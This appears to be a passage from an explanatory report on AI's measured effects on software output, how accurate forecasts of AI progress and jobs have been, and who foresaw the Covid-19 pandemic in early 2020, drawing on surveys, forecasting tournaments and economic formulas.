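The company did not reach its target until the tenth month. A programmer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use. The gain attributable to AI was about 1.5-fold under strict controls for company-wide changes each month. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so programmers weren't just splitting their work into more pull requests.

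Reviewing became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, people increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did. Programmers didn't have to undo or repair changes more often, which suggests that quality didn't fall, at least for now. He and colleagues call their evidence strong but caution that programmers chose when and how much to use AI, and that the company was unusually well suited to it. The gains were mostly in newer code, with almost none in old code similar to that in METR's first trial. The study couldn't separate the effects of successive models, so it can't confirm the sudden change that Karpathy described.

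Pull requests are still a long way from software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. In the study, commits (saved changes to a program) rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once programmers also used interactive agents, and 180% once they added autonomous agents. The gains were much smaller at later stages of producing software, as the following table shows. The figure for lines of code is from Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of the study, and the one for projects is from MIT Sloan's.

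| What the researchers counted | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | About eight times as many |
| Commits | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Releases | +30% |
| Total use of apps in four marketplaces | No increase |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the parts of the job that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simple textbook formula with this elasticity, and equal weights for both, shows how much that can matter:

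output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work AI does and H is the work people do, and both start at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Unlimited A would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% that the researchers found for releases.

The rest of the code may still have been useful. In these numbers, a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one, and much software never appears in an app marketplace. Some projects may also need more time to reach users. Still, a programmer who writes several times as much code could easily overestimate how much more software is reaching other people.

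### Whether other work will follow software

In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport observes that people treat coding tools as the first of many such disruptions. He surveyed more than 300 programmers, and most said they had shifted from writing code to instructing agents. People whose own jobs have changed this way may expect the same to happen soon to accountants and lawyers.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw almost the opposite lesson. They describe software work as deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result, and think AI has mainly sped up the building. Since software has so few legal barriers, they expect most other professions to change even more slowly. Their claims about present output are better supported than their claims about the future. They argue that people will keep making the decisions and taking responsibility even if AI becomes good at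 both, partly because law and custom can require it. That is a prediction about what societies will choose, and He's reviewers were already handing over much of the checking.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions a suggestion that an AI model with superhuman coding skills may have learned to plan and manage long tasks in general, and could then improve quickly at other work. METR's time horizons are much shorter for tasks on a screen than for software, which suggests that coding skills have carried over only partly so far, though they could still carry over more fully in later models.

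### Research that doesn't have to wait for customers

The most serious objection to relying on slow adoption is that AI companies can use AI to improve AI. A model that designs better training methods doesn't need approval from a hospital or insurer. Its users are a few thousand researchers at the company that built it, who are eager to try it and can change how they work within days. Capabilities could therefore improve very quickly while most of the economy is still learning to use last year's models.

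Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. The company had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines for tasks expected to take the same time. If Anthropic's code grew longer by the same proportion without doing more, the real increase would still be about fivefold.

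Epoch AI, a research institute, looked at the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those hours, so the figures are rough, and building a product isn't the same as doing research.

Research also has bottlenecks, including the computing power for experiments and people's ability to check results and choose the next question. If those stay fixed, much faster coding may add only a little to research progress, as it did to releases. If AI also takes over the checking and choosing, the formula's limit no longer applies, because AI could do both A and H. Evidence about ordinary software companies can't show which of these will happen.

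Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improving AI would still face limits outside the models on building and deploying powerful systems, and that better technical design can't remove those limits. They admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. They don't extend their argument about slow adoption to deliberate harm, since an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

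## Whose forecasts of AI have been closer to the mark?

Most groups in surveys and tournaments have underestimated AI progress on tests of what models can do. AI experts came closer than superforecasters, and a self-selected group who mostly expected human-level AI within about 15 years came closest, though they were tested over only one year. Two well-known predictions by insiders about jobs were too early, and a third, about mass unemployment by 2030, can't be judged yet. This evidence covers few outcomes, and hardly anyone has checked the accuracy of the public's forecasts.

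### What forecasters expected in 2022

The longest record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts on 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025.

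Four of those outcomes were about AI test results. Three were scores on benchmarks: MATH, which has competition problems for school students; MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which has questions about long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

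| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median expert expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. It happened in July 2025, three years after the forecasts rather than eight or thirteen. The experts did better on all four outcomes, but they too had given each one less than a 50% chance.

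Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters', and multiplying the results, gives a rough measure of how much better the experts did:

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But much the same advances in language models led to all four. If the outcomes count as one surprise, they favour the experts' view by only about 3 to 1, the typical ratio for a single outcome. The right figure is between the two, and probably closer to 3 to 1.

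The same tournament's climate questions are a reason for caution about the experts' lead on AI. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or specialists may tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, which happened to occur in AI.

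Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical member of either group did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile. This is the clearest available measure of the public's accuracy, but it covers all the subjects, not just AI.

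### Tests that experts expected to stay hard until 2030

LEAP began only in the summer of 2025, and most of its questions run to the end of 2026 or later. A few early results suggest that its forecasts were too low, but the strength of this evidence depends on the rules for settling each question.

In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% before the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the final answer to the forecasting question will now be at least 33%, even if models do worse on later sets of problems.

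A reader commented under that post that the set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, just four models had solved any of them. Each had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a model that solves 5 of 15 could have a true success rate from about 15% to 58%. Even the bottom of that range is slightly above 14%, so the experts' forecast was probably too low. But the institute counts the best score on any set, so luck can raise the answer but not lower it.

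The question about METR's 80% time horizon will provide little evidence about which group understands AI better, because the three forecasts are so close together. Experts, superforecasters and the public all forecast between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. METR's measurement in May had already passed the public's forecast but not the other two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's numbers. If the horizon kept doubling every four months after that, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December, and all three forecasts would be far too low. If it stopped growing in May, the experts and superforecasters would be about 20 minutes too high.

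In September 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute behind the FrontierMath test, declared the test's hardest tier saturated, which means that the best models solve nearly all of it. A year earlier, Murphy and colleagues had found that only 23% of LEAP's experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Epoch's announcement doesn't prove the other 77% wrong. LEAP's question covers only the three easier tiers, as they stood in April 2025, because Epoch was still adding the fourth, whose problems take specialists weeks or months.

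A model that can solve the fourth-tier problems should also solve most of the easier ones, so these experts will probably be wrong. But if Epoch changes the problems, the institute plans to have models tested on the original set, so even a perfect model would lose marks wherever an original answer was wrong.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

The biggest surprise so far has also been in mathematics. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert forecast was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

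About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. Its system produced a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which set the problem, allows an outside force. The proof also has a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said within three days that the problem had "apparently been settled", but promised an unhurried review. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

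Mathematicians have found one flaw in the presentation. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed in October that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In late November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* still described the proof as apparently correct but not fully checked.

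The claim about the Riemann hypothesis now has much better support than a blog post. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Nobody yet understands all of it. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that he "really did not see this coming at all".

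A third announcement covers only half of a problem, so it doesn't count as a solution. In November a committee of physicists accepted OpenAI's proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, guesses in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that the second half is "pretty far off".

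LEAP has not yet settled its question. Its rules require Clay to report that a solution exists and most of a panel of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI, but they don't require anyone to win the prize. Many of the respondents who gave low probabilities thought a "yes" for 2027 or even 2030 was almost impossible because Clay considers a solution for the prize only after it has been in print for two years. Read literally, the rules let LEAP answer "yes" for 2027 as soon as Clay confirms a proof. If LEAP waits for a prize, the answer for 2027 will be "no" and the one for 2030 could be "yes". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay hasn't decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof, and that its president told the BBC the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

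Some of the bolder experts had relied on an insider. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that his company, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one of the problems and might need another 12 to 18 months. He later turned out to have meant Navier–Stokes. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay institute, who thought in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems. Hassabis's estimate was off by only about two months, although a rival company solved the problem first. This is a single case, and it is easier to remember than similar predictions that failed.

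The public deserves little extra credit on this topic. Stanford HAI lists it as one of the two on which the public expected more than experts did, but the Forecasting Research Institute's own report describes all groups' answers as largely similar.

### Forecasters who expected a lot

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about where AI would be at the end of that year. The organisers recruited them mostly through X and a newsletter. Most said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These forecasters are closer to the popular image of an insider than most of LEAP's experts are. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

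| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
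| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecasts were mostly right about benchmarks. That is slightly generous, because it reached this conclusion when the best known OSWorld score was 66.3%, a figure it later corrected to 72.6%. Two of the five forecasts were very close, one was too high, and two were too low by 13 and 20 points. Some respondents got Cybench wrong because they didn't extend the existing trend. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat the same simple rule of extending the trend.

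About two thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting three years ahead, as in the tournament, or five, as in LEAP's questions for 2030. Even so, the score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 was already most of the way to the 50% that LEAP's public respondents expected for 2030.

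Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the results don't show that people who expect it soon are better at forecasting AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the group was about right on benchmarks and had a median date of 2030 for human-level AI, which would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But people who gave later dates could use the same reasoning to support theirs. A person can expect models to do very well on tests and still doubt that test results are good evidence of how well they do real work.

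Forecasters can also expect AI capabilities to improve faster than they do. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, came 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey. Both did worst on RE-Bench, where they overestimated progress.

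Revenue was the survey's largest miss. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even from the correct $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many respondents assumed would have given at most about $19 billion. The actual growth was almost fivefold. So the idea that enthusiasts are right about tests and too optimistic about the economy doesn't fit one of the few economic results available. (The amount is still small next to the economy as a whole, about a thousandth of yearly US output.)

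Forecasts of public concern about AI were too high. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but very few name technology as the country's most important problem.

### Predictions about jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both dates have passed, and the profession is still hiring. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists remain among the best-paid doctors.

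Hinton has since said that he was talking only about reading images and had spoken too broadly. This defence is partly fair, because AI did become good at reading some kinds of scan. But his advice was about careers, and it assumed that a radiologist's job would disappear once a machine could read the images.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. No agreed count exists for the whole industry, but the first date was clearly too early. By Andrej Karpathy's account, coding agents hardly worked before December 2025, three months after the six-month deadline. By 2026 many programmers had moved from writing code to instructing agents, so Amodei was right about the direction but perhaps a year or so too early. Even a correct forecast would be a poor guide to employment, because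 the amount of software programmers released grew much less than the amount of code they produced.

His warning of 10–20% unemployment is still unresolved because it runs until May 2030. When he gave it, US unemployment was a little over 4%, so the rate would have to more than double to reach 10%. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reviewed the research and found that AI's effect on total employment was still small, although some evidence suggested that it was reducing entry-level hiring in the occupations most exposed to it. Employers filing layoff notices in New York hardly ever blame AI, which is also consistent with a small effect.

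His warning looks most plausible for entry-level hiring. At the 15 largest technology companies, the share of new hires with at most a year of experience had fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7% when LEAP asked about this in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expects the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some respondents attribute the fall to AI and others to the wider economy. Most of the fall came before coding agents worked well, so it is hard to attribute to them, though companies may have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve.

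LEAP's experts have made job forecasts that can eventually be scored. They predicted how the number of jobs in groups of white-collar, blue-collar and service occupations would change from January 2025 to January 2028 and January 2031. The white-collar group, which includes lawyers and software developers, grew by 1.6% in the year to May 2024. Over the same year, the number of customer service representatives fell by nearly 5%, but the number of primary school teachers also fell, by about 1%, and nobody attributes that to AI. A change of a few percent in one occupation therefore won't show who was right.

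### Were experts too slow and company leaders too fast?

The first half of this is probably true for tests of mathematics and programming, but early results exaggerate it. Suppose an expert forecasts that models will pass some test in 2030. If they pass it in 2026, we learn that year that her date was too late, but if they won't pass it until 2035, we can't tell that her date was too early until 2030 is over. The questions that settle early are therefore mostly ones on which progress was fast. The 2022 tournament is less affected by this because its questions about MATH, MMLU and QuALITY had fixed dates, and those forecasts were also too low.

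There is much less evidence for the second half. Hinton's forecast failed and Amodei's forecast about code set too early a date, but the one that matters most for workers has not yet been resolved. Nobody drew a random sample of company leaders' predictions, and journalists are more likely to revisit a bold prediction that failed than a dull one that came true. Leaders also seldom give probabilities, so a vague prediction can go unscored, while LEAP's respondents have to give a number each time.

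The comparison also judges different people on different questions. Nobody has scored the leaders' benchmark forecasts, though Hassabis at least did well on them, and the experts' job forecasts can't be checked until 2028. Both groups may turn out to have made the same mistake about jobs. An expert could even forecast employment correctly by accident, by underestimating the models and overestimating employers' willingness to replace people with them.

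Accuracy so far doesn't help settle the larger disagreements either. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

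## Who warned of the pandemic in early 2020, and who was right?

Health officials gave some of the earliest public warnings about Covid-19, but most experts who forecast its size expected too few cases and deaths. Investors and superforecasters largely missed it too. Some bloggers and technology investors prepared weeks before their governments acted, though few of them made forecasts that anyone can score. The American public was more worried in February 2020 than people in the AI industry suggest when they say that only a few saw the pandemic coming.

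### From Wuhan to the lockdowns

On 31 December 2019, World Health Organization (WHO) staff in China noticed a statement about cases of "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health authority. According to WHO's official chronology, which is also its account of its own conduct, Chinese scientists had identified a new coronavirus by 9 January, and Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January (WHO, 2020).

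Some people in China knew more than the public did. According to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang on 3 January for spreading "false rumours" about a new virus. On 14 January, national health officials warned of a major public health event, but only in a closed conference call. The same day, WHO tweeted that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission", but told a press briefing that limited transmission was "certainly possible". A week later, WHO's regional office said people were clearly infecting each other.

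On 23 January, the day China locked down Wuhan, a WHO committee of 15 independent experts split evenly over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Several members thought they had too little information, and the rules allowed no intermediate warning. *Timeline COVID-19*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare, records that WHO then admitted an error in its risk assessment and raised its rating. The committee met again on 30 January, and WHO declared an emergency. At that point there were 98 known cases and no deaths outside China.

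Official messages in February mixed urgency with reassurance. On 4 February, WHO's director-general told governments to prepare while they had "a window of opportunity", since only 176 cases had been reported outside China. On 15 February, he complained that governments were showing little urgency in funding the response. Malay Mail (2020) reported that Donald Trump at first played down the risk. Newspaper coverage was just as mixed. On 2 February, the New York Times reported that specialists thought the outbreak looked more and more like a pandemic, but it and other newspapers also ran articles about panic.

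The clearest American warning came on 25 February from Nancy Messonnier, who led work on respiratory diseases at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the CDC's transcript (2020), she said that spread within the country was "not so much a question of if this will happen anymore" but of when. She had told her children to expect serious disruption and had asked the local school superintendent what would happen if schools closed. KFF Health News' press round-up *Not a question of if but when* includes a report that her message seemed to conflict with WHO's position. Yet a day earlier, the leaders of WHO's mission to China had warned that much of the world was not ready for the measures China had used.

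Messonnier also said that the virus was not yet spreading within American communities, and she counted 14 cases, excluding people the government had flown home. But the CDC was mainly testing travellers and their close contacts, and its test kits had been faulty, so only 12 state and local laboratories could use them. Such limited testing could hardly detect an outbreak among people who hadn't travelled.

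Share prices fell before most Western governments acted. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen about 13% from its mid-February peak by the end of that month, and about a third by late March. Italy locked down the whole country on 10 March, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic the next day, and Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. Asadi, Bouvier and colleagues (2020) reported in *The coronavirus pandemic and aerosols* that by the end of March there were more than 800,000 confirmed infections and 40,000 deaths worldwide, and millions of people were confined to their homes.

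### What Americans feared in February

AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020) summarizes a poll taken from 13 to 16 February, shortly before the market fell. Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu scarier than coronavirus for Americans, February poll finds* gives the full figures, which fit that headline less well than one might expect. Of 1,074 adults, 22% were extremely or very worried that they or a relative would catch the coronavirus, and 23% said the same about flu. Another 23% were somewhat worried about the coronavirus, compared with 40% for flu.

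It was reasonable at the time to be more afraid of flu than of the coronavirus. The question was about catching the disease, and the CDC had confirmed only 15 coronavirus cases in the United States, in the middle of a flu season with millions of cases. Someone could have expected a terrible pandemic by summer and still have thought they were more likely to catch flu that week. The polls didn't ask how bad the outbreak would become, so they can't show how many Americans expected a severe pandemic.

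Gallup (2020) found that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried about exposure to the coronavirus rose from 36% between 3 and 16 February to 60% between 2 and 13 March. The rise was larger among Democrats than among Republicans.

The public was probably more wrong about the government than about the virus. In Gallup's February poll, 77% were confident the federal government could handle an outbreak, when the CDC was struggling to supply a working test. A month later, the share had fallen to 61%.

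### What disease modellers forecast

Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich began surveying American infectious disease modellers on 17 February, before any large computer model of the US outbreak was public. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) covers 13 weekly surveys. In all, 41 modellers took part, with about 19 in a typical week. The results went to health officials as well as the public.

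Most of the modellers' forecasts took the form of a lowest, a most likely and a highest number, which McAndrew and Reich turned into a probability distribution for each person. They then averaged the distributions:

f(x) = [f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_E(x)] / E

Here E is the number of modellers and f₁(x) is the probability the first modeller assigns to the value x. Averaging the probabilities keeps disagreement visible. If half the modellers expect about 5,000 cases and half expect about 30,000, the combined forecast has two peaks and a wide range rather than one narrow peak at 17,500.

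In weekly surveys, the modellers forecast how many laboratory-confirmed cases the US would have by Sunday. In the first four surveys, their combined median was on average 51% too low. In the first five surveys, the typical modeller scored worse than a hypothetical "unskilled forecaster" who gave equal probability to every number between the lowest and highest anyone had named.

The forecasts in the survey of 16 and 17 March were especially poor. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compares the survey's 80% ranges, which should contain the true number four times out of five, with the later count.

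| US cases confirmed by | Modellers' 80% range | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2020 | 7,061 to 24,180 | 33,404 |
| 29 March 2020 | 10,500 to 81,500 | 139,061 |

The count for 29 March was above the highest number that 15 of the 18 modellers had thought possible. Some of this error arose because laboratories were quickly testing more people and finding infections they would have missed a week earlier.

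McAndrew and Reich present the same forecasts more favourably, reporting that the 90% range contained the true value in all 13 surveys. The two accounts are compatible. The forecast for 29 March was made almost two weeks ahead, so it isn't among the 13, and the count for 22 March must have fallen above the 80% range but inside the 90% one. This means the modellers as a group thought a count that high had a roughly 5 to 10% chance. The average error from the fifth survey on was only 2.5%, even though the median in the 16 March survey was at least 28% too low, so errors in the other direction must have offset it.

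The modellers also greatly underestimated the number of undetected infections. Their estimates in early March were a hundred to a thousand times lower than most estimates researchers made a year later. According to some of those later models, perhaps only one infection in 1,000 had been confirmed.

Yet the same people warned that many Americans could die over the year as a whole. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, they put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of 2020 at 66%, and of more than 250,000 at about 45%. The count reached about 337,000. In late March, a computer model that the federal government used was still predicting 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

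Skilled amateurs did not clearly do better or worse than the modellers. In early May the modellers' median forecast for the year's deaths was 256,000, and that of forecasters on the website Metaculus was 197,000. Both were too low, and the amateurs' forecast was further off, but Recchia and colleagues think the Metaculus forecasters beat the modellers on several other Covid questions. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared people's forecasts with those of computer models, and reports that people tended to predict cases better, but that in the two studies on Covid they predicted deaths worse than the combined models.

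### British experts and laypeople in April

Recchia and colleagues asked experts and members of the public in the United Kingdom the same four questions, and nearly all of them answered between 7 and 12 April. The experts were 140 people who answered a call on social media, including 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists (some had more than one role). The public sample was 2,086 adults from two online panels. Each person gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

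| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |

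The experts were more accurate than the public on every question, and they judged their own uncertainty better. But if people had judged their uncertainty correctly, each person's ranges would have contained three of the four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8, and the public's contained 0.5. Skill with numbers closed little of this gap, since the average was only 0.7 even for the most numerate quarter of the public.

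The public overestimated the virus's fatality rate more than threefold, but expected only a twenty-fifth as many people to catch it as actually did. These errors partly cancel out, so the public's forecast of total deaths was only a third lower than the experts'. Many of the experts had presumably seen early estimates of the fatality rate, and that may explain their lead on the last two questions more than foresight does.

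These were quick guesses, and the experts may not resemble the scientists who advised the government. The infection numbers and fatality rates that the guesses were checked against are also estimates. Britain had already been in lockdown for two weeks, so the survey came too late to show who had seen the pandemic coming. But two studies from March suggest much the same pattern. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a UK survey, found that health workers underestimated the pandemic's scale and length, though by less than other people did. In mid-March, researchers also asked Germans how many people in their country would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The actual death toll passed the median answer 16 days later.

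### Bloggers, investors and a room full of smoke

The best-known early warning from outside public health is *Seeing the Smoke* (2020), a post by Jacob Falkovich on the blog Putanumonit. He belonged to the rationalists, an online community interested in probability and in correcting errors of reasoning. By his account, several rationalists in Silicon Valley and elsewhere were stocking up and cancelling large gatherings by early February, and on 13 February Vox published an article mocking technology people for worrying.

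On 17 February a fellow rationalist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, asked online how markets ought to react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most people who replied thought prices should be falling, but most decided to trust the market over their own judgment. Falkovich hadn't actively traded a share in ten years, but he sold a tenth of what he owned and bought respirators and beans. His timing was almost perfect, but even at the bottom of the market the sale would have saved him only about 3% of what his shares had been worth. Prices recovered by August, so he had to buy back before then to keep the gain.

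Falkovich published his post on 27 February, two days after Messonnier's warning. It contains few new facts about the virus, because he thought his readers already had enough facts but lacked social permission to act, which he offered them. He argued that journalists, traders and ordinary people would all rather be wrong than look strange. He also blamed people's trouble with exponential growth.

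The title refers to an experiment by Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. As Themantic Education's *Key Studies* describes it, participants filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke poured in through a vent. When participants were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When the other two people in the room were actors who ignored it, 10% did. In groups of three real participants, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. If each of the three had an independent 75% chance of reporting it, at least one would do so 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

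The samples were tiny. The 38% was three of eight three-person groups, and the 10% was one person out of ten. Later evidence also complicates the usual lesson that crowds don't help. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video footage from several countries, in which bystanders stepped in during about nine in ten real fights, and more often when more people were around. But a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent could be steam. People seem to look to others mainly when they aren't sure what they are seeing, as was the case in February 2020.

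The comparison doesn't hold for what the other people knew. The actors in the waiting room had no information about the smoke, so following them was a mistake. Someone who stayed calm in February because share prices were at a record was copying people who had studied the matter and had money at stake, which usually works well. The experiment doesn't show when to stop copying such people.

There is some direct evidence that embarrassment kept people quiet. In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson apologises to a friend who had emailed him on 4 February, and whose parents both later caught the virus. He writes that fear of ridicule had kept him from warning his friends properly. Falkovich's claim that rationality had taught him to see the danger is harder to accept because, as one reader commented, rationalists had each other for company, so worrying about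 the virus didn't make them look strange to the people whose opinion they cared about.

### Was it a failure of prediction?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, offered a different explanation in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, 14 April 2020), arguing that the pandemic was hard to predict. On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world would have 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. American share prices had reached a record on 12 February. If the best forecasters and the best-informed investors missed the pandemic, he says, it makes little sense to blame journalists for missing it too.

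Alexander instead blames people for how they acted on a small probability. He had once surveyed a forum about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Frequent users of the forum, many of whom had paid for cryonics, gave it a 12% chance of working, and a control group with no interest in it gave it 15%. The two groups had nearly the same belief, but the frequent users thought a 12% chance was worth the price. Alexander says that in early 2020 most people treated "we have no proof of a disaster" as if it meant "there will be no disaster". He thinks a 10% chance of a devastating pandemic should have been the headline.

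His reasoning is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A precaution is worth taking if

p × B > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, B is the harm that the precaution would prevent if the disaster came, and C is what the precaution costs. Falkovich put the price of a month's dry food and disinfectant at $100. At p = 3%, the purchase pays if it would save more than about $3,300 of harm in a pandemic, and the buyer can eat the food anyway.

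The probability of disaster matters a great deal when governments consider expensive measures. Suppose closing schools and workplaces would cost a country $500 billion (an invented figure). To be worthwhile, the closures would have to prevent $2.5 trillion of harm in a disaster if its probability were 20%, and almost $17 trillion if it were 3%. Alexander says a 10 or 20% chance would have justified quarantines and social distancing, which may be right, but the one forecast he cites was 3%. That forecast covered only one month, so the same people would have given a higher chance of disaster eventually. By his own account, then, better predictions would have affected the decisions governments found hardest.

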